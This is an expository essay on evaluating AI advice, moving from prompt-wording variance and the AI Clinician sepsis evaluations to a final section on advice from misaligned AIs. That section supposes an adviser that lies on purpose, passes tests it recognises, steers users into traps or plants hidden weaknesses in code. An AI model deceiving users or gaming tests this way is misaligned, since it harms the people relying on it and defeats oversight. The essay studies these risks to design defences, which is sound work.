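The first term on the right is the variance due to chance, and the second is the variance due to wording. With p at 97%, the total variance is 0.0291, but the engineers used each wording only once, so they cannot tell how much of it comes from each source.

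Suppose the engineers start again with five wordings and ask the AI each one 20 times. It recommends the dikes three times, all under the same wording. If wording made no difference, all three would fall under one wording only about 4% of the time, so the engineers would have some reason to suspect that this wording affects the advice.

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) used this design on a large scale. Xia rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, including anxious, very polite and poorly educated, while keeping the medical facts the same. Xia gave every version to eight models three times in Chinese and three times in English, measured how much the answers varied by chance across identical repeats, and then checked whether changing the style made them vary more.

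Restyling the Chinese prompt hardly changed the vocabulary of the five strongest models' answers. Two answers to the identical prompt had an average overlap of 0.640, on a scale where 1 means the same vocabulary. Answers to the standard version and a restyled one overlapped by 0.624 to 0.636. For three of the five styles, the drop was too large to attribute to chance, so style had a small effect, well within the 0.05 margin Xia had set in advance.

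A different measure would have given the opposite result. When Xia counted how many standard medical terms from the case appeared in the answer, the share fell from 37% to 30% for the poorly educated style. The models had kept the information but repeated the patient's own phrase, "a heavy pressure in the chest", where the record had a technical term. Word overlap can miss a reversed recommendation, since an answer that changes "operate" to "do not operate" keeps nearly all of its vocabulary.

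These were also common illnesses with known diagnoses, which the three best models got right about 97% to 99% of the time. Wording may matter more where the answer is less clear. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about the ordinary meaning of legal language and found their answers inconsistent across variants of the question.

Shrivastava and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024. They wrote 20 versions of their crisis scenario that all had the same meaning, and set the temperature to zero to remove most of the chance variation. The answers still differed, but much less than answers to the identical prompt at the normal temperature of 1. For most models, rewording had about as much effect as raising the temperature to 0.2. They state in their abstract that rewording can cause more inconsistency than sampling, but when the rewording kept the meaning, this was true only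 in comparison with sampling at very low temperatures.

The table shows which of the studies with fixed answers tested wording separately. The agreement figures are not directly comparable, because more runs give an adviser more chances to differ. An adviser that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give the same answer on all three runs 73% of the time, and on all five runs 59% of the time.

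| Study | Cases | Runs | Every run matched | Tested wording separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landon and colleagues | 4 hospital decisions | 5 | 50% | No |
| Narayan and colleagues | 67 aneurysm patients | 5 | 81–84% | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | 76 nuclear crises | 5 | 25–72% | Only by adding sentences |
| Xia, five strongest models | 400 diagnoses | 3 | 80–95% | Yes |

Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the options on every run, so their 43% reflects both chance and sensitivity to order. On the escalation questions, they found only a mild preference for options in particular positions, which suggests that order was not the main cause.

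None of these designs can be used to distinguish an AI that is guessing from one choosing between plans of nearly equal value, so the engineers also need the AI's estimate of each plan's value.

### Knowledge or a fixed leaning

Low variation is just as ambiguous. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 yes-or-no dilemmas three times each. Two of the models never changed an answer, yet they must have disagreed with each other on at least 15 dilemmas, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes to 42% of the proposed actions and the small and much older Llama-3-8B to 17%.

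Advice varies even more in contract law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 recommendations from five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and economists have long argued over this question, partly because they disagree about whether a promise matters once nobody loses money. A client who asked only one of these models could have mistaken what was in effect one side of that debate for settled advice.

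A tester can distinguish knowledge from a bias toward one answer by changing the facts so that the right answer changes too. Posner and Saran did this with an experiment that other researchers first ran on 61 US federal judges. A passenger injured in a car crash sues the driver, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas law would cap part of the damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000. A court in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the crash happened. A court in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the closest connection to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where the passenger and driver both live.

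The eight versions of the case vary the court, the place of the crash and which of the two people deserves more sympathy. Kansas law is correct in four versions and Nebraska law in the other four, so an AI that always chose Kansas would be perfectly consistent but right only half the time. GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, changing its answer with the legal facts but not with the sympathetic details. The judges chose the correct law 52% of the time, about what chance would produce.

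Posner and Saran hesitate to call the judges' other decisions mistakes. South Dakota's test is deliberately loose and gives judges some discretion. Legal realists also argue that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law develops partly because they do. If that is right, some of the variation among the judges reflected good judgment, and GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it followed the rules.

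The engineers can use the same design by doubling the barrier's price to €240 million and leaving everything else unchanged. The dikes' expected cost is then €100 million lower than the barrier's, even if the map is right. An AI that still recommends the barrier 97 times in 100 would be favoring it without support from the city's figures.

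## Can outcomes show that advice was best?

Another way to judge advice is to follow it and see what happens. But if the city builds the barrier, it will never see how the dikes would have performed, and it has only one estuary to learn from. Hospitals treat thousands of patients with the same illness and record the results, so medicine is a fairer test of how much outcomes can show.

Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 90 of 100 past patients, and 54 survived (60%). The other 10 received treatment B, and 7 survived (70%). An AI now recommends B for everybody. If all 100 had received B, the 7 would still have survived, but B could have saved all of the other 90 or none of them, so survival could have been anywhere from 7% to 97%. By the same reasoning, survival under A would have been between 54% and 64%. That range lies inside the range for B, so the records alone can't show which treatment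 would have saved more patients. Any narrower estimate has to rely on assumptions about how the doctors chose treatments.

### Judging new advice from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would have performed from records of decisions made under another rule. Many of its methods build on importance weighting, which counts each past patient according to how much likelier the AI was than the doctors to choose the treatment that patient received:

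V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = (AI's chance of choosing patient n's treatment) / (doctors' chance of choosing it).

N is the number of patients, and Rₙ is 1 if patient n survived and 0 otherwise. The doctors chose B 10% of the time and the AI always chooses it, so each patient on B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each patient on A has a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate under the AI's advice is (10 × 7)/100 = 70%.

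The weights make ten patients stand in for a hundred, but they still provide only ten patients' worth of information. The 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%, so B could easily be worse than A. More records would narrow the interval, but they would not correct the estimate if the patients on B were healthier to begin with. The same totals could hide this pattern:

| | Received A | Survived | Received B | Survived |
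|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 30 | 24 (80%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Severe cases | 60 | 30 (50%) | 0 | – |

Here A did better than B among comparable patients, and B looks good overall only because the doctors never used it on severe cases. If the hospital recorded severity, an analyst can weight mild and severe cases separately and see both the reversal and the lack of evidence about B in severe cases. If the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and didn't record it, the analyst would see only 70% against 60%.

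Intensive care adds another difficulty, because doctors make many decisions about each patient. The weight of a whole hospital stay is the product of the ratios for each interval t:

w = Π π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the patient's recorded condition, aₜ is the treatment, and each π is the chance of choosing that treatment in that condition. If the AI always makes the same choice in the same condition, any stay in which the doctors departed from that choice even once has a weight of zero. Doctors who agreed with the AI 80% of the time, independently in each interval, would match it throughout only about 5.5% of stays lasting 13 intervals.

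Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how much data remains after this filter. The test data covered 3,855 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short (3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 for patients in general). Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167 patients.

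The basic estimates were so unstable that they fell far outside the possible range. A standard remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. With one version of this remedy, the best rule appeared to be never to give sepsis patients fluids or blood-pressure drugs. That rule's score counted only patients whose doctors had given them neither, and they were less ill than the rest.

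### The AI Clinician

Later in 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in *Nature Medicine*. The paper presented a system that recommends doses of two sepsis treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). Three of the paper's five authors had also co-written the earlier paper with Gottesman.

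The researchers used records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one teaching hospital. For each four-hour period, they assigned the patient to one of 750 states based on 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and blood tests. They grouped treatments into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. From 80% of the admissions, they estimated how likely each treatment was to move a patient from one state to another. They used these estimates to build a simulation in which survival for 90 days scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. An algorithm then found the treatment with the highest expected score for each state.

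The team built 500 versions of the AI, each with a different grouping of patients, and kept the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated score in held-out data. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The estimated score, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 84.5 for the AI's rule and 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The AI recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose doses were closest to the AI's recommendations had the lowest death rate.

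"Optimal" is accurate for the simulated hospital, just as a plan for dikes and quays can be provably best for the problem as someone wrote it down. Whether the advice was best for patients depends on how closely the simulation resembled them. According to the paper, the system needed prospective trials, meaning tests on new patients.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the AI Clinician paper's results showed the earlier warning sign. In most of the 500 versions, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the AI was never graded on the hardest cases, because when a very sick patient died despite standard care, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected the AI's score if the AI would have chosen a different treatment.

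Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour intervals. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with a vasopressor within four hours, and the record may then show normal pressure alongside the drug. An AI could learn from such records to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. When they built their own version, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

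In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that they had published a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. They fairly objected that the reconstruction used a different model, only 5,366 patients and a single cherry-picked chart. On the no-drug result, they explained that the method discards everyone who received a drug and so evaluates only the healthiest patients. They argued that if the same bias had shaped the AI's advice, the AI would mostly have recommended no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors used.

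This explains the no-drug score but doesn't show that the AI's score is reliable. The AI's score also came only from patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done, and the reply does not show that those patients were typical. Jeter and colleagues overstated the problem by suggesting that the AI could learn to game the evaluation, since it learned from the simulation and not from the weighted score. But the team used the weighted score to choose among the 500 versions, which could have favoured a version whose score was inflated by this selection of patients.

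The finding about matching doses is even weaker. Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of graph for a rule that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody, and in both cases the patients whose treatment was closest to the rule died least often. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are small compared with the largest ones, so patients with a big gap between their actual and recommended doses were mostly very ill. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that their graph averaged the gaps over a whole stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

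Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) later replicated the study with the original code in *Trajectory Inspection*, and looked for states in which the AI recommended aggressive treatment that doctors rarely chose. One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were removing fluid. The AI recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that treatment only 6 of the 632 times they saw a patient in her state, and all six patients had survived. With the most common treatment, 148 had survived and 13 had died. The AI recommended the rare treatment because its survival rate was 100% rather than 92%, although the 95% interval for six survivors out of six goes down to about 54%.

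There were other cases like this. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the AI's recommendation, that recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 observations. The usual treatment in 99 of those states included no vasopressor, but the AI recommended one in 87. Komorowski and colleagues had said in their reply that the AI doesn't suggest treatments that doctors almost never use, citing the 513 of 750 states where more than 5% of doctors' choices matched the AI's. In the other 237 states, at most 5% did.

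The reply had also defended the simulation by showing that it reproduced the real death rate (22.5%) and average length of stay (about 14.5 intervals). Ji and colleagues found that the simulated lengths of stay fit the real ones poorly despite the matching average, because far too many simulated patients left early. More than half of the simulated survivors left intensive care while still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% of the real ones.

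Rerunning the method would also have raised doubts. In their own sepsis experiment, Gottesman and colleagues repeated the learning procedure on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the program that groups patients into states. The new rules agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. Each rule was optimal for its own simulated hospital, so optimality in a simulation was little guide to what to give a patient.

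### What the records leave out

Importance weighting gives the right answer on average only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) considers this assumption almost always false when nobody knows exactly how the decision-makers chose. Doctors learn things from a patient's appearance or conversation that they never record. Records of flood defences would have the same problem if richer cities built more barriers and maintained them better.

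Small hidden influences compound quickly over a series of decisions. If unrecorded facts can make the doctors' true chance of choosing a treatment differ from the estimate by a factor of 1.1 in each interval, the weight of a 13-interval stay can be wrong by a factor of 1.1¹³, or about 3.5. Namkoong and colleagues therefore look at cases where hidden facts affect only one decision, such as whether to start antibiotics on arrival. They can then test the comparison's robustness by calculating how strong the hidden influence would have to be before the rule that looks better might be worse. Without any limit on the hidden influence, the analyst again gets ranges like 7% to 97%, which are too wide to show which option is better. The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990.

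Complete records might still not be enough if doctors all do much the same thing. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on data from 33,779 sepsis patients to predict how the illness's severity would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models given the doses of fluid and vasopressor did hardly any better than models without them. Replacing the real doses with zeros, or with doses from elsewhere in the data, barely increased the error.

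The doctors' doses did vary, and other models could not predict them well from the patient's condition. But the variation made no measurable difference to the outcomes. Perhaps most doses within the usual range work about equally well, in which case an AI that recommends only one of them is choosing among options that barely differ. Park and colleagues also accept that their models may have failed to use the doses. In either case, when experts act more consistently, their records provide less evidence about the alternatives.

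### From records to the bedside

Researchers can ask doctors to judge the advice before any patient depends on it. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) had three senior doctors review ten patient records and state which doses they would give and how uncertain they were. The AI Clinician's vasopressor dose fell outside all three doctors' ranges 23% of the time, compared with 3% for the dose the patient received. For fluids, the figures were 10% for the AI and 13% for the dose given. The pilot was tiny, and a system meant to improve on doctors' decisions isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them.

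The next step was to run the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", which the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes as withholding its recommendations from the doctors on duty. Imperial College London's registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a later study that would show the advice at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants. That study would test whether the system is practical to use, in preparation for a large randomised trial of whether patients benefit. In early 2026, more than seven years after the paper with "optimal" in its title, the registry still listed the study as not yet enrolling.

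In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward would catch dangerous advice. The researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves and made some of it unsafe by recommending extreme doses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. The study could measure this because extreme doses are recognisably wrong even when nobody knows the best dose. It could not test whether doctors would notice advice that was safe but second best.

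### What a randomised trial can show

Good results on past records don't guarantee good results in use. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney injury alert that performed well on old data but made outcomes worse when hospitals adopted it. A randomised trial can directly test whether advice helps in use. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 patients to doctors who see an AI's advice and 1,000 to doctors who don't. If 780 patients survive in the first group and 740 in the second, survival is 4 percentage points higher with the advice, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 7.7. This would be good evidence that the advice helps, because random assignment balances severity between the groups on average, whether or not anyone recorded it.

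But it would be evidence of an average benefit over ordinary care, while an optimal recommendation has to beat every available alternative. Another adviser might have saved 850 patients. A trial comparing all the alternatives would need a group for each one. The AI Clinician chose among 25 treatments in each of up to 18 intervals, which makes about 10²⁵ possible sequences.

The average is also weak evidence about any one patient. A gain of 4 points could mean that the advice saved 4 patients in every 100 and harmed nobody, or that it saved 10 and caused the deaths of 6 others. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how doctors respond to AI treatment advice, calls the effect of treatment on individual sepsis outcomes "largely unknowable".

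Testing a system on new patients isn't enough without random assignment. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* praises a study of the sepsis alarm TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start.

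*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) combined off-policy evaluation with a randomised experiment. The AI system recommends whichever treatment had the lowest death rate among the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records. On the records of 6,928 other patients, it scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors by weighted importance sampling (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). But for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower. That difference alone could be due to chance (interval −6.24 to 1.38), but the drop compared with simpler cases was statistically significant. A hospital that saw only the overall score would not have known about this weakness, which affects the cases where doctors most want help.

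The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors between four and six complex cases each. They randomly assigned each doctor to see one recommended treatment, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Each doctor also handled one case without the AI. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

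| Advice shown | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than doctors without advice, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Doctors chose at least as well with the recommendation as without it, even though it was usually not one of the best treatments (first and second rows). When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a neighbouring treatment instead, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors. A few said that the AI had made them think harder about the case.

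A trial of advice therefore measures the combined effect of the advice, its presentation and the person who receives it. Bad advice can lead to a good decision if it makes the person reconsider, so a successful trial would not even show that the recommendations were usually right. This experiment also measured agreement with five experts rather than survival, so a treatment better than any the experts favoured would have counted as a mistake.

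Scoring an AI is much simpler when the question has a known answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports one such test, a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO gave the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

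These are strong results. The researchers could calculate them without knowing what would have happened to each patient under a different treatment, because each case came with a diagnosis to compare against. A correct diagnosis narrows the choice of treatment, sometimes to a single option, but in sepsis it leaves most of the choice open. Every patient in the AI Clinician's records met the definition of sepsis, and the dispute was only about what to give them next.

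## How should one act on advice from an AI that may be misaligned?

So far the AI's errors have been accidents, such as a misread map or a tempting wrong answer. A misaligned adviser, one whose goals differ from those of the person it advises, can be wrong on purpose. Suppose the city's AI answers 1,000 questions a year and has a goal that the barrier would serve. It can answer 999 questions correctly and recommend the barrier whenever anyone asks about flood plans, a wrong answer that costs €120 million. It would then be right 99.9% of the time and never change its advice.

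An adviser that is deliberately wrong can repeat its answer as consistently as one that is right, so 100 identical answers are no evidence that its advice is right. Testing it on questions with known answers, such as the heights of other quays, doesn't help the engineers much either, because an adviser that recognises a test has a strong reason to pass it.

### The chess oracle

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this problem with chess. Before the game, the player gets one of two advisers at random. One tries to help the player win, and the other tries to make the player lose. Both are far stronger than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds of getting each adviser but not which one they have, and the odds are bad enough that ignoring all advice is better than following all of it. The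 question is whether another rule for using the advice would do better than either of these.

A player would stop listening to an adviser that recommended terrible moves, so a hostile adviser has to give advice that looks sound while it steers the game toward a position where a move looks good but loses a few moves later. This is risky for the adviser, since the player may spot the trap in time or use the earlier good advice to reach a position that wins without further help.

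The best move in a chess endgame can look absurd to a person, so a friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong. It can't prove its good intentions by explaining itself, because a hostile adviser could give the same explanation.

Sometimes a player should follow advice blindly. Suppose a prize lies behind one of N doors and the player has no idea which. A guess wins with probability 1/N, while following the adviser wins whenever the adviser is friendly. With ten doors, the player should follow an adviser that is only 15% likely to be friendly. A chess player in a hopeless position is in much the same situation. The city's situation is different because it already has a reasonable plan, and bad advice could make it worse off.

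Miller and colleagues suggested training the player, both advisers and the opponent by machine learning, then finding how low the chance that an adviser is friendly must fall before the player stops listening. A threshold of 40% would worry them more than one of 20%. To test whether the advice had any effect, the player would choose a move before hearing it, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. Their paper only proposed the experiment, but researchers have since run games with deceptive advisers. The city could easily take a similar precaution by writing down its preferred plan before it asks the AI.

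### Robust trust

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, worked out the best rule for a user who knows how likely the adviser is to be truthful. The adviser has evidence that the user lacks and reports a belief, such as a 90% chance that the old dike is sound. With probability α, it reports what it really believes. Otherwise it can report anything. The user picks a rule for turning reports into actions and scores each rule by

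α × (average payoff if the reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that a misaligned adviser could cause).

The second term saves the user from having to guess what a misaligned adviser wants. Dworczak and Smolin proved that any optimal rule is equivalent to using a *trust region*, a connected set of beliefs that the user accepts at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the user acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on its edge. (With more than two possible states of the world, the right point on the edge depends on what is at stake in the decision.)

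Suppose the engineers think the old dike is as likely to be sound as not. They will spend more on reinforcing it the less likely they think it is to be sound, and the cost of a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. A truthful adviser's belief could be anywhere from 0% to 100% with equal chance. By Dworczak and Smolin's formula, the trust region then extends on either side of 50% by

(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / 2α.

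If the adviser is truthful with probability 80%, the region runs from about 33% to 67%. At 90% it runs from 24% to 76%. At 50% or below it shrinks to a single point, and the engineers should ignore the adviser.

We can check the upper edge by counting. Out of 1,000 such advisers, 800 are truthful, and about 261 of those report more than 67%. The dike is sound in about 84% of their cases. The 200 hostile advisers do the most damage by reporting a high number when their real belief is low, so the 100 whose real belief is below 50% also report more than 67%. The dike is sound in only 25% of their cases. In total, the dike is sound in about 243 of the 361 cases with a high report, or 67%. The engineers should therefore treat a report of 99% as if it were 67%. They can take a report of 60% at face value, because a hostile adviser does more harm by reporting an extreme number.

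Asking again doesn't widen the region of reports that can be taken at face value. The same adviser gives every answer, so a hundred reports of 99% should still be treated as 67%. Dworczak and Smolin suggest a similar procedure for software that estimates the chance of cancer from a scan. Doctors would use moderate estimates as reported, but would need further tests or a second opinion before treating any result as nearly certain.

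The rule is different when the user has only two options and no private information. Then it is almost always best to trust every report or none. Let G be the average gain from the first option, counting only the cases where it is better, and L the average loss, counting only the cases where it is worse. The user should trust the adviser if α is above

max(G, L) / (G + L).

With the earlier figures, the barrier costs the city €20 million less than the dikes if the map is right and €40 million more if the quay is low. There is a 10% chance that the quay is low. Suppose the AI knows which is true. Then G is 0.9 × 20 = 18, L is 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the threshold is 18/22, or about 82%. If the AI is less likely than that to be truthful, the city should build the barrier whatever the AI recommends. Paying €1 million to survey the quay is better than relying on the AI unless the AI is more than about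 95% likely to be truthful.

The city's rule for handling advice is optimal, but the advice itself may be good or bad. Suppose the city thinks the AI is 75% likely to be truthful, and the optimal rule is therefore to ignore its advice. If the AI was truthful and warned that the quay was low, the city has lost €40 million by following the best rule available to it.

The threshold of truthfulness above which advice can be useful never falls below 50% when there are only two possibilities, but it can be much lower when there are more and the user can act on small differences in their likelihood. Suppose one of four stretches of dike is weak and the engineers have no idea which. An adviser that is truthful 30% of the time names a stretch. A hostile adviser would confuse the engineers most by spreading its lies evenly over the other three, but the named stretch would still have a 30% chance of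 being the weak one, compared with about 23% for each of the others. The engineers should therefore inspect the named stretch first. Dworczak and Smolin proved that, with N possible states of the world, the threshold always lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows.

### Limiting what the AI can do

A user can also reduce the damage before asking for any advice. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) begins with a lie that no check against known facts would catch. A hospital knows that a treatment helps 40 of 100 patients and harms the other 60. It tells the AI which 40 patients have a certain trait and asks how the trait relates to the treatment's success. The treatment helps exactly those 40, but a misaligned AI reports that it helps none of them and two-thirds of the patients without the trait. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report fits the hospital's records.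 The hospital then treats the 60 patients without the trait, all of whom the treatment harms.

In the revised version, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the hospital, rather than the AI's report, determine how many people are treated. The hospital also limits how informative the AI's data can be. In the example, there are 180 patients, 80 of whom would benefit. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each one harmed as −1. The last column is for a cautious hospital that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

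| What the hospital allows | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, 80 patients treated | +80 | −80 | −20 |
| Full data, 30 patients treated | +30 | −30 | −7.5 |
| Limited data, 30 patients treated | +30 | −10 | +5 |
| No AI, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Limited data" means that in any set of patients the AI can pick out, at least a third would benefit from the treatment. A misaligned AI that selects 30 patients must then include at least 10 who would benefit. An aligned AI can still find 30 who would all benefit, because 50 of the remaining 150 would also benefit, which is exactly a third. If it found any more, fewer than a third of the rest would benefit.

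Fudenberg and Liang proved that this design is the best for a hospital with these weights. With full data, capping the number of patients never improves the trade-off, because each patient gained in the best case is matched by one lost in the worst. Limiting the data can improve it. If a treatment helps fewer than half of a group, a cautious hospital should let the AI have data that identify the patients who would clearly benefit, but withhold data that identify those the treatment would clearly harm. If the treatment helps more than half, the hospital should do the reverse. A hospital that becomes more cautious should first stop using the AI for the groups where the usual outcome is most predictable, and keep using it longest where the odds are close to even.

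A cap could help the city decide which of its 60 kilometres of old dike to reinforce, but it doesn't help with a single choice between a barrier and a dike. The limit on data is also hard to apply, because the hospital has to be sure that the data can't reveal more than a certain amount about who benefits, without knowing how the data relate to benefit. Fudenberg and Liang treat these limits as free choices and leave open how to derive them from real data. A very capable AI might also find patterns in the data that the hospital didn't know were there.

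### Consensus sampling

The third approach combines several models, some of which may be hostile. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, were worried about harms that nobody can find by inspection. If an AI writes the software for the barrier's gates, for example, it could plant a weakness that no reviewer would notice. Their method has to know the probability that each model gives to each possible answer, which developers can calculate for most language models. Someone chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe out of k, and R, the number of attempts. The method then works as follows:

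1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Return the answer with probability (average of the s smallest of these) / (average of all k).
4. Otherwise try again. After R failed attempts, return no answer.

Suppose the city asks three models for a flood plan and assumes two are safe. The dam is dangerous in a way nobody at the city has noticed, and model C is trying to get it built.

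| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of drawing it | Chance of keeping it | Returned per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 60% | 50% | 0% | 36.7% | 68% | 25% |
| Dikes | 39.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 29.9% | 67% | 20% |
| Dam | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 33.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

With ten attempts, the city ends up with the dam about 0.2% of the time and with no answer about 0.3% of the time. If it instead took the advice of one model picked at random, it would end up with the dam a third of the time.

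The theorem covers any set U of unsafe answers, whether or not anyone can say which answers are in it:

chance of returning an answer in U ≤ R × (average chance of an answer in U among the s models least likely to give one).

In the proof, whatever the hostile models do, the result is the same as if the safe models had written R answers and the hostile models had then chosen one of them, or none. Here R is 10 and each answer from a safe model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so the chance that any of the ten is dangerous is at most 10 × 0.1%, or 1%.

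The theorem does not rule out a hostile model influencing which plan the city gets when the safe models are divided between two plans. In the same picture, if model C puts all its probability on the dikes instead of the dam, the chance that the method returns the dikes rises from 44% to 64%. Kalai and colleagues also accept that the method may discard the best answer, because it cannot distinguish a lone model with a brilliant plan from a lone malicious one. They prove that their algorithm makes the best possible trade-off between risk and abstaining, but this result also describes the procedure rather than any plan it returns.

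The limit is also of little use against common errors. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) pointed out that if a model has a 5% chance of producing something harmful, a limit of ten times that chance gives no real protection. The method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, such as hidden messages or planted weaknesses in code, but ordinary bad advice about flood defences is much more common.

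How often the method gives no answer depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each answer. If most of the models are safe, the chance of getting no answer is at most (1 − overlap/s)ᴿ, where s is the number of safe models and R is the number of attempts. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance is at most 35% for ten attempts and 0.5% for fifty, but fifty attempts also make the limit on risk five times as high. Long answers from separately trained models may hardly overlap. Kalai and colleagues see this as the next problem to work on, and note that overlap is more natural for short answers such as yes or no.

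Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that the method abstains too often and that hostile models can weaken it by giving safe answers almost no probability. Their version keeps the rejected answers and returns one of them if every attempt fails. In their experiments it was both safer and more useful than the original. But the original method's limit on risk holds however the hostile models collude, and the new version adds a risk. If the models overlap so little that each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, ten attempts all fail 90% of the time, and the user gets a rejected answer. For a decision as large as the city's, it seems better to get no answer and keep investigating.

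### Where the numbers come from

Each of these methods needs a number that the user may not have. Dworczak and Smolin assume that the user knows α. Fudenberg and Liang need only the weight that the user puts on the worst case, although their 2025 version notes that one can read this weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned. Kalai and colleagues need the number of safe models, and concede that assuming any particular number is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". Kalai also said "I don't have an answer" to the question of how to get good models.

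A good track record is weak evidence for any of these numbers. Engineers who think the AI is 80% likely to be aligned should still think so after it answers 50 test questions correctly, if a hostile adviser would have done the same. Fudenberg and Liang suggest, as future work, letting the user learn from outcomes over time, but the user would then have to rely on the AI early enough for it to do harm. The city only needs to know whether α is above or below 82%. If its engineers' estimates range from 50% to 75%, it can ignore the AI without settling on one estimate.

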